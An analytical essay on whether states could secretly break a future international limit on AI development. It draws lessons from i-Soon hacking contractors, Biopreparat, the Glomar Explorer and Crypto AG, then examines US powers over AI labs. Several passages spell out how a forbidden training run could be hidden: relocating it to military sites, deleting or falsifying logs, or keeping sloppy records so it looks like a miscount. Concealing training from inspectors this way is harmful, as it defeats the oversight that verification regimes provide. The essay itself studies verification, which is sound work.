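*A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering*, a study of the leak by the cybersecurity company HarfangLab, found that clients sometimes gave i-Soon targets. In other cases, i-Soon broke into a network first, then offered a few sample documents to agencies that might buy the rest. Some chats suggest that it kept access to networks in the hope of finding a customer later. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes employees discussing NATO material that a client did not want. One of them, who was short of money, suggested lowering the price.

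American prosecutors described China's use of hacking contractors in March 2025, when they charged 12 Chinese nationals. Ten of them, including two police officers, were connected with the contractor i-Soon. The Justice Department (2025) alleges that i-Soon worked with at least 43 police and state security bureaus, carrying out some hacks on request and others on its own initiative, and that it charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

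The other two defendants, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, were further from the government. Prosecutors say that Yin stole data from American technology companies, law firms, universities and others, and that he and Zhou sold it to customers, only some of whom had links to the Chinese state. Zhou sold some of Yin's data through i-Soon. A police bureau that bought files this way might not know who had stolen them, or from whom.

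A government that buys this way can cause a break-in without ordering it. Suppose that a hack costs a contractor $5,000 in wages, and that it expects a one-in-four chance of selling the results for $40,000. Its expected income is $10,000, so it will go ahead without instructions. If the agencies raise their prices, contractors will hack more networks, though no official has named a target. (The cost and the odds are invented, but the price is within the range that prosecutors allege.)

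The first time i-Soon offered a bureau unrequested files, the hack may have been the company's own idea. But prosecutors say it sold to these agencies from about 2016 to 2023, and officials who kept buying must have understood that they were paying for future break-ins as well as past ones. If the company had been breaking an AI limit, the early cases might have been involuntary breaches, but the later ones would have been directed breaches, because the state was knowingly funding them. A defence ministry could similarly get a forbidden AI model by letting developers know that it would pay very well for the most capable system.

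The 2015 agreement deals badly with this market. According to the Justice Department, contractors stole a great deal of information that the Chinese government did not want and sold it to other buyers. China's agencies could therefore keep a hacking company in business with orders for political spying while it sold trade secrets to private firms. The agencies might not then be "knowingly" supporting the thefts of those secrets.

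### What tied the companies to officials

Technical evidence can connect a break-in to a group of hackers. FireEye's analysts looked at the hackers' tools, language settings and working hours, the scale of the operation, and the kind of data taken. In i-Soon's case, a program visible in a leaked screenshot had the same internal name as one that American investigators had attributed to Chengdu 404. None of this evidence shows whether an official asked for the work. FireEye doubted that the Chinese government directed or supported all 72 groups to the same degree.

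Evidence about officials' involvement came mostly from messages and financial records. In a 2020 case against two hackers who allegedly worked both for themselves and for the MSS, prosecutors said an MSS officer gave one of them malware when he could not get into a human rights group's mail server. In the Hainan Xiandun indictment, prosecutors alleged that a local university helped manage the company's payroll. Leaked contracts linked i-Soon to its customers, but a contract for an email system does not show which hacks the customer requested.

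Defence lawyers have had almost no chance to challenge this evidence, because most of the defendants are in China. The main exception is Xu Zewei, who worked for Shanghai Powerock. Italian police arrested him in July 2025 at the United States' request, and Italy extradited him on 25 April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy*. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, notes that Chinese hackers rarely appear in American courts.

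Prosecutors accuse Xu of stealing COVID-19 research in 2020 and of taking part in the Hafnium campaign, which broke into thousands of computers worldwide. They say he told a Shanghai state security officer that he had entered a Texas university's network, and that the officer then told him which scientists' mailboxes to copy. If a court accepted this account, the exchange would be good evidence of state direction but weaker evidence of a breach of the 2015 agreement, because a government might want vaccine research to protect its population rather than to help a drug company. Xu's lawyer in Italy argued that the police had arrested the wrong man.

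### Beijing's denials

China has consistently denied supporting hackers. When an American security company accused a PLA unit of widespread theft from companies in 2013, a foreign ministry spokesman called such accusations "irresponsible and unprofessional". Chinese officials have often added that the United States is the bigger hacker, a charge that became more persuasive when Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance that year.

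Beijing has also blamed private criminals. In 2015 American officials discovered that hackers had stolen the personal records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, and they suspected the Chinese state. That December, around the first ministerial meeting under the new agreement, the state news agency Xinhua reported that investigators had found the theft to be a criminal case, not a state-sponsored attack. China had reportedly arrested some hackers but did not publicly identify them, so outsiders could not tell whether the police had caught the real thieves. Whoever was responsible, the theft was ordinary espionage, which the agreement allowed.

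After the i-Soon leak, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that she was not aware of it and that China "firmly opposes and cracks down on all forms of cyberattacks". She may have been unaware, although the Associated Press had reported the day before that Chinese police were investigating how the files had got out. There was no sign that the police were investigating the hacking, and one i-Soon employee said that managers had told staff to continue working as normal.

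### How far China broke the promise

China's hacking contractors predate the agreement, so they were not created to get around it. i-Soon opened in 2010, prosecutors date Wuhan XRZ to about the same year, and Yin had allegedly been hacking since 2013. Agencies also had ordinary reasons to hire contractors. Dakota Cary, an analyst quoted by The Record, thinks the police used them because they lacked skilled hackers of their own. The Justice Department's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* says the arrangement also obscured the government's involvement. Both explanations could be true, but a government that already hires such companies does not need to set up new ones if it later wants to break an agreement.

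The agreement never covered most of i-Soon's known work. i-Soon's victims included foreign ministries, newspapers, a religious organisation and critics of the Communist Party, and China could have ordered all of those hacks without violating the agreement. Jamestown says that contractors such as i-Soon also excel at stealing trade secrets, but its example is an attack on a Canadian supplier of online chat software, and it does not identify any secrets taken. In the best-tested case of commercial spying by the MSS, an American court sentenced the officer Xu Yanjun to 20 years in prison in 2022. He mainly tried to recruit employees of aviation companies, so most of his work was not "cyber-enabled" theft.

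Worsening relations with the United States explain only part of China's alleged hacking after the agreement. The United States imposed its first large tariffs on China in July 2018, and that November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. But the alleged theft from Trimble took place in January 2016, and the Tianjin and Hainan indictments describe hacking that continued through the years between the promise and the tariffs. Worsening relations may have led China to steal more, and they probably also made Washington more willing to accuse it publicly. Washington charged Boyusec's staff in 2017 without mentioning the Chinese state, then openly accused Beijing a year later, during the trade war.

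If the Tianjin and Hainan allegations are accurate, some of the hacking was cheating on the agreement. China most likely reduced its commercial hacking for a time, while regional state security offices continued some of it with the help of companies. It is less certain that the central leadership approved particular thefts, since it could have set broad goals and let the provinces choose targets. But leaked chats that HarfangLab examined suggest the police ministry gave provincial offices software flaws found at a hacking contest, which would mean a national ministry helped equip the hackers.

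Beijing also had many chances to learn about the companies. According to an Associated Press investigation carried by KVIA, their existence is an open secret in China. The United States publicly named Chengdu 404 and its managers in 2020, yet HarfangLab believed that the company was still operating in 2024. As with the trader Karl Lee, public American charges made it hard for China's leaders to claim they did not know. They could still say that the accusations were false, but under Obama's test they had to investigate, and there is no public sign that they did.

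## Biopreparat: how the Soviet Union broke a treaty behind a civilian enterprise

Biopreparat was a Soviet state organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and secretly developed biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned this work, and the Soviet Union was both a party to the treaty and one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the official texts. Outsiders still argue about what the leaders knew in the cases of the ring magnets and the hacking contractors, but Biopreparat was clearly a directed breach. It went on for about 15 years before anyone outside learned how large it was.

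Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the fullest history of the programme in 2012, after interviewing former weapons scientists. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) summarised their findings for the US Congress. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) examined why Moscow expanded the programme. Their evidence on Biopreparat is better than their evidence on the armed forces' work. Zilinskas has noted elsewhere that defectors and memoirists described only the ostensibly civilian part of the programme, while the Defence Ministry ran the larger and more important part in strict secrecy.

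### A promise without inspections

Britain's first draft of the convention would have banned research on biological weapons and provided for inspections. According to Leitenberg, the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

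Some of the pressure for the program came from scientists. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal. A top-secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The Soviet Union wanted better medicines and crops too, so its cover story was partly true.

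### How the cover worked

Biopreparat reported to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which ran the weapons programme. Its civilian identity was a cover story of the kind the Soviets called a "legend". Soviet industry already used microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein, so another organisation with microbiologists and fermentation tanks looked ordinary.

The equipment was weak evidence of a weapons program, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) described peaceful and military research on disease as "virtually indistinguishable". Medical researchers, like weapons researchers, study how virulent a germ is, how it behaves in the air and how cheaply a factory can grow it. The Soviet Union also had legitimate reasons to work on anthrax. Military scientists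 had developed a vaccine for livestock, and in 1960 Soviet vets gave it to 140 million animals.

At least seven or eight plants also stood ready to produce thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order to prepare for war. In peacetime, a visitor to one of these plants might have found only unused capacity.

Zilinskas writes that the programme had a higher classification than even nuclear weapons, because a treaty was about to make it illegal. Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the armed forces planned to use what Biopreparat developed. Officials told the public that the work was on medicines, while scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend briefings by the KGB, the security service, which told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that their country had to do the same. Some scientists found this crude, but others may well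 have believed it.

President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and journalists had watched the army destroy its stocks. The Soviets responded that Washington had moved the work into universities and private companies. The charge was false but hard to disprove, because inspecting army laboratories could not prove that a drug company was innocent. Some American officials had even encouraged it. Leitenberg reports that after November 1969 a double agent working for the FBI and the US Army told the Soviets that a covert programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, so before then the White House could have sincerely denied sending any such message. Leitenberg concludes that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision to break the treaty.

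Estimates of the programme's size differ partly because they cover different things. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities under Biopreparat and three ministries, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the 2012 history in Strategic Studies Quarterly, gives 65,000 people for the whole programme. For Biopreparat alone, The Spectator (1993) reported 25,000 employees and a budget of 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s, while other estimates reach 40,000 employees. Wright's Guardian obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), mentions only "several thousand scientists and technicians" developing weapons. That lower figure may leave out support staff and people who did ordinary civilian work.

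### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) puts the death toll at 68 or more. The spores came from Compound 19, a military anthrax production site that was not part of Biopreparat. Maintenance workers there had failed to replace a vent filter.

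A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published the first public report that October. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring, and found evidence of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister. They apparently already had much of this evidence but did not understand it until they knew where to look.

In March 1980 the Soviet government blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. The cover story was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. American intelligence agencies rejected it, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, was not persuaded by their case. An American professor who had been living in the city told him that nothing had seemed unusual. In 1988 Soviet scientists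 presented autopsy data at meetings in the United States, and the next year Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

The United States had weakened its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge it could not substantiate. Even proof of a leak from Compound 19 would not have settled whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, because the treaty allows defensive research with dangerous germs.

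Meselson changed his mind after Moscow let him bring a team to the city in 1992. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team's article, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. The meat story had never convinced American intelligence, but it had divided outside experts for more than a decade.

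### Two defectors

In October 1989 a delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences travelled to Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons, according to the record of the *Meeting of Working Groups of the US National Academy of Sciences*. They met at the Shemyakin Institute, which Ovchinnikov had directed until his death. Zilinskas quotes a later director who said the institute was among those chosen to carry out the government's "biosecurity" decrees. Some of the staff at the institute had therefore probably worked on the programme that broke the treaty under discussion.

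Later that month Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France. His civilian post gave him a reason to travel that a scientist at Compound 19 was unlikely to have. He told the British that Biopreparat was a vast weapons organisation and was using genetic engineering to develop new germs.

Britain and the United States protested to Moscow on 14 May 1990, and Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions over the next 14 months when they pressed the Soviet leadership to end the programme. After long negotiations, American and British experts visited Soviet biological sites in January 1991. Their hosts had had more than a year since Pasechnik's defection to prepare, but the journalist David Hoffman reports in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) that the visitors left even more suspicious. Unlike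 ordinary inspectors, they could compare what they saw and heard with Pasechnik's account.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, joined a return visit to American sites in December 1991. He found no weapons programme there, contrary to what the KGB had told him, and moved to the United States the following year. His memoir, *Biohazard*, describes Biopreparat as the hub of a network of more than forty sites. His rank gave him a wider view than Pasechnik had, but some of his claims are better supported than others. For example, he wrote that the Soviet Union had prepared to arm intercontinental missiles with germs, but Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead.

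According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the full scale of the programme came to light with the defections of 1989 and 1992. Washington had already suspected a breach because of evidence from satellites, intercepts and a fatal accident, but its public accusations had, if anything, understated the problem.

### Who in Moscow knew

Kremlin papers that Hoffman obtained show officials arguing in January 1990 about how much to admit. The foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans and saying that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons, and the ministry withdrew the proposal. His objection suggests that a government can feel it has to keep lying to protect an old denial, even when it is becoming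 more open about other things.

Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, was among those who knew about the concealment. In May 1990 his American counterpart, James Baker, gave him a paper on the programme during a car journey. Baker recalled Shevardnadze replying that "he didn't think it could be so" but that he would check. If the online biography *Lev Zaykov* is right, Shevardnadze had attended a meeting ten months earlier about the risk that inspections under a planned chemical weapons treaty would expose the programme. In August 1990 he told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

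It is less clear how much Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew. The day after the May protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent him a letter about the programme. Hoffman calls the letter selective, says that officials lied even to Gorbachev, and considers Gorbachev's earlier role unclear. Leitenberg says that Politburo papers prove that Gorbachev knew of an illegal programme and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders. Both could be broadly right. Gorbachev may not have known everything the generals were doing, but if he knew that the programme existed, his denials were false.

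Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. He said the KGB had admitted to him that the outbreak had a military cause, and that he had believed the weapons work there was over when the laboratories had moved to another region. This account served his interests, but it is believable because Moscow did move anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

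In February 1992 Yeltsin told President George Bush that the American accusations were true, and repeated this publicly in the spring. He had less to lose than his predecessors because he could blame a state that no longer existed. Leitenberg adds that the United States had forced the admission. Yeltsin promised to close the programme but left the same officers in charge. In September 1992 Russia agreed to give Britain and the United States access to its military laboratories, but talks on how to do this collapsed in 1996. Under President Putin, Russia has gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

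### Comparison with a private AI developer

Biopreparat is an imperfect comparison for an AI company, first because of its ownership. It belonged to the Soviet state and took orders from the General Staff. Its civilian appearance could hide what its laboratories were doing, but anyone who proved that work also proved the state was responsible. With a private developer such as DeepSeek, proof of a forbidden training run would not establish whether officials had ordered it, so the government could still deny responsibility after it could no longer deny the run.

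Staff mobility probably makes an AI programme harder to hide. Soviet scientists could rarely travel, whereas AI researchers often change employers, attend foreign conferences and know their rivals personally. Travel restrictions like those reported at DeepSeek would reduce this difference. A training run is also much shorter than the Soviet programme, so insiders have less time to expose it.

Suppose that 500 people at Biopreparat knew enough to expose it, and that each independently had a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance of exposure would be about 10 per cent in one year and 78 per cent over 15 years. If 100 engineers know about a forbidden training run that lasts a year, and each is ten times as likely to talk, the chance that at least one talks during the run is only about 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real people influence each other. A defector can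 still prove the breach after the run, but too late to stop the model from being trained.

Commercial incentives could make a private company better cover than Biopreparat was. Biopreparat needed its civilian work to explain its equipment, but it had no customers for antibiotic-resistant plague. An AI company can use the same chips, staff and often the same model for legal business and for a forbidden purpose, and its customers help pay for all of it. Profit also gives the company its own motive to break a limit, so the state could believably claim that it had not authorized the breach, which it could never have done with Biopreparat.

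Analysts could see Soviet factories in satellite images but not what was growing in the tanks, and satellite images of data centres have the same limitation. However, the Soviet programme also left physical evidence outside the factories. It tested biological weapons in the open air on its Aral Sea island, and the accident at Compound 19 left bodies that pathologists could examine years later. A secret training run would leave no such traces, though it could leave computer records for inspectors to examine unless the company had deleted or falsified them.

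The convention had no inspections, so the Soviet case offers little evidence about how well they would work. It mainly shows how long a determined government can cheat when nobody has a right to look. An AI limit could include routine inspections from the start, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for private chemical plants, but these might still fall short at military sites. Leitenberg reports that Western assistance programmes later gained access to Biopreparat's sites and helped convert them to civilian work, but that the Defence Ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when he testified in 2014. A government that let inspectors into its AI companies could similarly move a forbidden project to a military data centre and refuse them entry.

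## The United States: cover companies in the past, AI laboratories today

The United States has also hidden government work behind private companies. In the 1970s the CIA passed off a salvage ship as part of a mining venture by the billionaire Howard Hughes. It also secretly owned a Swiss maker of encryption machines for almost half a century, at first jointly with West German intelligence. Neither operation broke an arms treaty, but both show how an American agency set up private cover and who discovered it. Today's American AI laboratories are genuine private companies, and in 2026 one of them, Anthropic, fought the Pentagon in two courts. The government still has considerable power over them, and foreign governments would want to know whether it could use that power in secret.

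### The Glomar Explorer

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying three nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific. The Soviet navy searched for the wreck but could not find it. American intelligence located it northwest of Hawaii, more than three miles down. By 1970 CIA engineers had concluded that only a huge claw lowered from a ship could raise it, according to the CIA's *Project AZORIAN*. The agency needed a cover story to explain why a very large ship would sit over one spot in the ocean for weeks.

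The CIA chose deep-sea mining as its cover. Gizmodo quotes a memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that called mining "particularly suitable", partly because the industry was in its infancy. Few people could have said what a normal mining ship looked like. The CIA hired Howard Hughes's Summa Corporation to build the ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, with Hughes posing as its owner. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser notes that he was Summa's only stockholder and had a reputation as a "pioneering entrepreneur". He therefore had no other investors to satisfy, and the public expected unusual projects from him. Liang Wenfeng's control of DeepSeek would offer a similar advantage.

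The CIA also paid for research into whether deep-sea mining could make money, according to Southern Fried Science's *The Glomar Explorer*. The minerals were real, and after the ship's secret work ended, a group of companies used it for experimental mining.

Chuck Cannon, who worked on the design of the ship's hull with Global Marine's chief engineer, at first heard only the cover story that he was joining a Hughes-backed effort to mine manganese (Milgrom 2020). Workers built the claw under a roof and loaded it into the ship from a submerged barge, out of sight of satellites. The crew who raised the wreck must have known the real purpose.

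The ship reached the site on 4 July 1974. The CIA's accounts differ on whether it worked there for more than one month or more than two. Soviet ships watched for much of that time without stopping the operation. Part of the submarine broke off during the lift, so the CIA planned a second voyage.

That voyage never took place, because burglars had broken into a Summa office in June 1974 and stolen a document linking Hughes and the ship to the CIA. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* recounts how the agency asked the FBI for help, the FBI brought in the Los Angeles police, and the search attracted reporters. CIA director William Colby persuaded those who had learned of the project to keep quiet for a time. But the Los Angeles Times published part of the story on 7 February 1975, and the journalist Jack Anderson revealed the rest on 18 March, ending a cover that had lasted more than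 four years. By late June a Soviet ship was guarding the wreck, and the White House cancelled the second voyage.

President Ford's administration neither confirmed nor denied the reports. In 1976 a federal appeals court considered a journalist's request for records of Colby's appeals to the press, and accepted in principle that an agency may refuse to say whether such records exist. Lawyers still call such a refusal a "Glomar response". It lets American officials lawfully avoid confirming a secret link with a company without lying.

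### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company based in Switzerland, sold encryption machines to governments. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, owned it from 1970 and rigged many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages. Miller (2020) revealed this in the Washington Post article *The intelligence coup of the century*, using the two agencies' internal histories. The Daily Herald also ran the article, as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. The people behind the histories were proud of the operation, which may bias their account, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine.

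The arrangement grew out of a friendship between Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American codebreaker William Friedman. In 1951 the two agreed over dinner that Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. Payments followed, and by 1967 the National Security Agency (NSA) was designing the inner workings of a new model. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND agreed to buy the company for about $5.75 million, half each. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies and bearer shares, which do not require a named owner. The BND came to fear exposure and in 1993 agreed to sell its half to the CIA for $17 million. Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994.

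Only one member of the new board, who also ran the company day to day, knew of the CIA's involvement. Later chief executives knew too, but most of the roughly 250 employees did not. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring point out in *Operation Rubicon* that secrecy also helped the agencies keep Crypto's customers around the world.

Executives let engineers believe that odd designs came from a consulting arrangement with the German company Siemens, but those closest to the algorithms became suspicious. In 1977 the chief executive fired Peter Frutiger, who had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll and quiet. A year later NSA officials worried that a new engineer, Mengia Caflisch, was "too bright to remain unwitting". She later designed an algorithm so strong that the company sold the 50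 machines containing it to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

In 1979 the agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whose reputation discouraged questions from staff and customers. The agencies decided that any weakness in the algorithms should be undetectable by the usual statistical tests and, if someone found it, be "easily masked as implementation or human errors". They had thus prepared the excuse of an innocent mistake in advance. An AI laboratory could do the same by keeping careless records, so that a forbidden training run would look like a miscount.

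Crypto's cover survived repeated suspicion. Argentina suspected the company's machines during the 1982 Falklands War, but Widman persuaded it to keep buying. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Buehler, and held him for nine months, although he did not know the machines were rigged. When Buehler and Frutiger took part in a Swiss television report in 1994, Crypto's chief executive disputed on air what he knew to be true. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran was soon buying again. The owners sold the company's assets in 2018, and journalists exposed the CIA's role in February 2020, almost 50 years after the purchase.

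The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto because they suspected its links with the West. The cover therefore worked on governments all over the world, but not on Washington's main adversaries. Under an AI agreement between the United States and China, each side would have to deceive that kind of rival to hide a breach.

Switzerland's intelligence service also kept the secret from its own ministers. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates a parliamentary committee's findings, the service learned of the foreign ownership in autumn 1993. It later used Crypto's weaknesses itself, with American consent. Swiss police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but could not find out who owned the company, and no defence minister learned the truth until August 2019. If another government had asked in 2000, the Swiss cabinet could have truthfully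 denied knowing. The committee still held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for Crypto's activities, because one of their agencies had cooperated with the Americans. Swissinfo reported that the committee also blamed the cabinet for poor supervision.

### Secret work by American organisations at home

Project Clear Vision is a closer precedent for an AI limit, because it raised the question of a treaty breach. In the late 1990s the CIA had Battelle, a private research organisation in Ohio, build and test copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons designed to deliver germs, and government lawyers reportedly disagreed about whether a copy made for defensive study was legal. After the New York Times exposed the project in September 2001, the US government defended the work as its own and did not use Battelle to deny responsibility.

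American telephone companies also did secret work for the government after the attacks of September 2001. President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international communications without warrants, and several companies cooperated. Qwest reportedly refused to hand over call records because it doubted the request was legal. The New York Times held back its story on the interceptions for about a year at the White House's request, then published it in December 2005. In 2006, a retired AT&T technician, Mark Klein, released documents about the company's role. Customers sued, but in 2008 Congress protected the companies from liability.

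This history suggests that large American companies will sometimes do legally doubtful work in secret if officials appeal to national security. The press and former staff exposed the work, but only after about four years, which is long enough for an AI laboratory to finish several training runs.

### Contracts and shareholdings

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's Claude became the department's most widely used frontier model, according to a congressional report that Asia Times cites. The military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. During the war with Iran, a targeting system that included Claude helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

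These contracts are far larger than the average of about $170,000 that CSET found for private Chinese suppliers of AI to the PLA. The comparison is rough, because the American figures are ceilings rather than amounts paid, and the Chinese figures leave out classified purchases. But American laboratories clearly do important military work. The Pentagon was mostly buying access to systems that the companies had also developed for other customers, who brought in much more money, so the contracts do not show that it decides what the laboratories train.

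In August 2025 the US government also took about 10 per cent of Intel, the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, using grants that the previous administration had awarded but not yet paid. Under the announced terms it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. State-linked investors hold only about 5 per cent of DeepSeek, so a test based on shareholding would make Intel look closer to its government than DeepSeek is to China's. Intel does not train frontier models, however. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, which probably put more pressure on the company than a minority shareholder could.

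### Legal powers over AI companies

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders needed for national defence and fill them before others. Officials reportedly threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. Lawyers disagree about whether it could force a company to make something the company does not normally sell, such as a model without its usual restrictions. If the government ordered a secret training run under the act, the laboratory could at least ask a judge to block it.

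The act also lets the government collect information from industry. In 2023 President Biden used it to require companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The government gave up a routine way to learn about very large runs. If it later denied knowing about a forbidden run, the denial would be easier to believe, but the government would be partly to blame for not knowing.

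Surveillance law can compel companies to give a narrower kind of help. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress widened in 2024, let officials direct communications companies to help collect foreigners' messages in secret. Yahoo refused a similar order in 2007. A secret court ruled against it, the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and the public did not learn that the company was Yahoo until 2013. Yahoo had a hearing before independent judges, which Chinese law does not offer a company in its position, but it could not tell its users about the order.

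Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can also bar inventors from publishing a patent application if publication might harm national security, even if the government did not fund the invention. Neither this law nor the surveillance law would let an official order a laboratory to exceed a training cap. Like China's security statutes, both laws are better suited to keeping work secret than to making a company do it.

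### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. In March the government declared it a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to stop contractors from using Claude in defence work.

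The courts split over the government's two designations of Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government on one. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

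The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to block authorised military work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. But the majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

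On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

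The dispute is good evidence that an American laboratory can refuse a military demand and keep arguing about it in public. It is weaker evidence about secret cooperation, because a laboratory that quietly agreed to a request would not file a lawsuit. Other contractors have also seen what can happen to a company that openly refuses. The military reportedly continued to use Claude for targeting in Iran after Trump had banned it, which weakened the government's position.

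### The June suspension and the September accord

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer instead of sorting users by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

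The government apparently feared that users could bypass safeguards meant to limit Fable 5's help in finding software flaws. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow problem, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) reported that the company complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access.

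After this order, Washington could not easily claim that it was unable to stop a laboratory it knew was breaking a limit. It could still claim not to have known, since a training run is much harder to detect than a product sold publicly. The same power could also obstruct verification. International inspectors in an American laboratory would mostly be foreign nationals, so the Commerce Department could forbid the company to show them a model, much as China's data law could stop a developer from giving them its logs.

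The White House Accord on Super Intelligence added little to the government's knowledge. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September. According to IANS, it calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no enforceable federal duties. A government that relied on it would depend largely on the companies to report their own breaches.

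### Chinese descriptions of American firms

Chinese foreign ministry spokespeople have said that many countries, including the United States, practise military-civil fusion, and that large American companies do both civilian and military work. They have also cited Crypto AG and Snowden's disclosures in response to US warnings to other countries about Huawei. After the Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese military companies in June, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of misusing national security to discriminate against foreign businesses, according to Asia Times.

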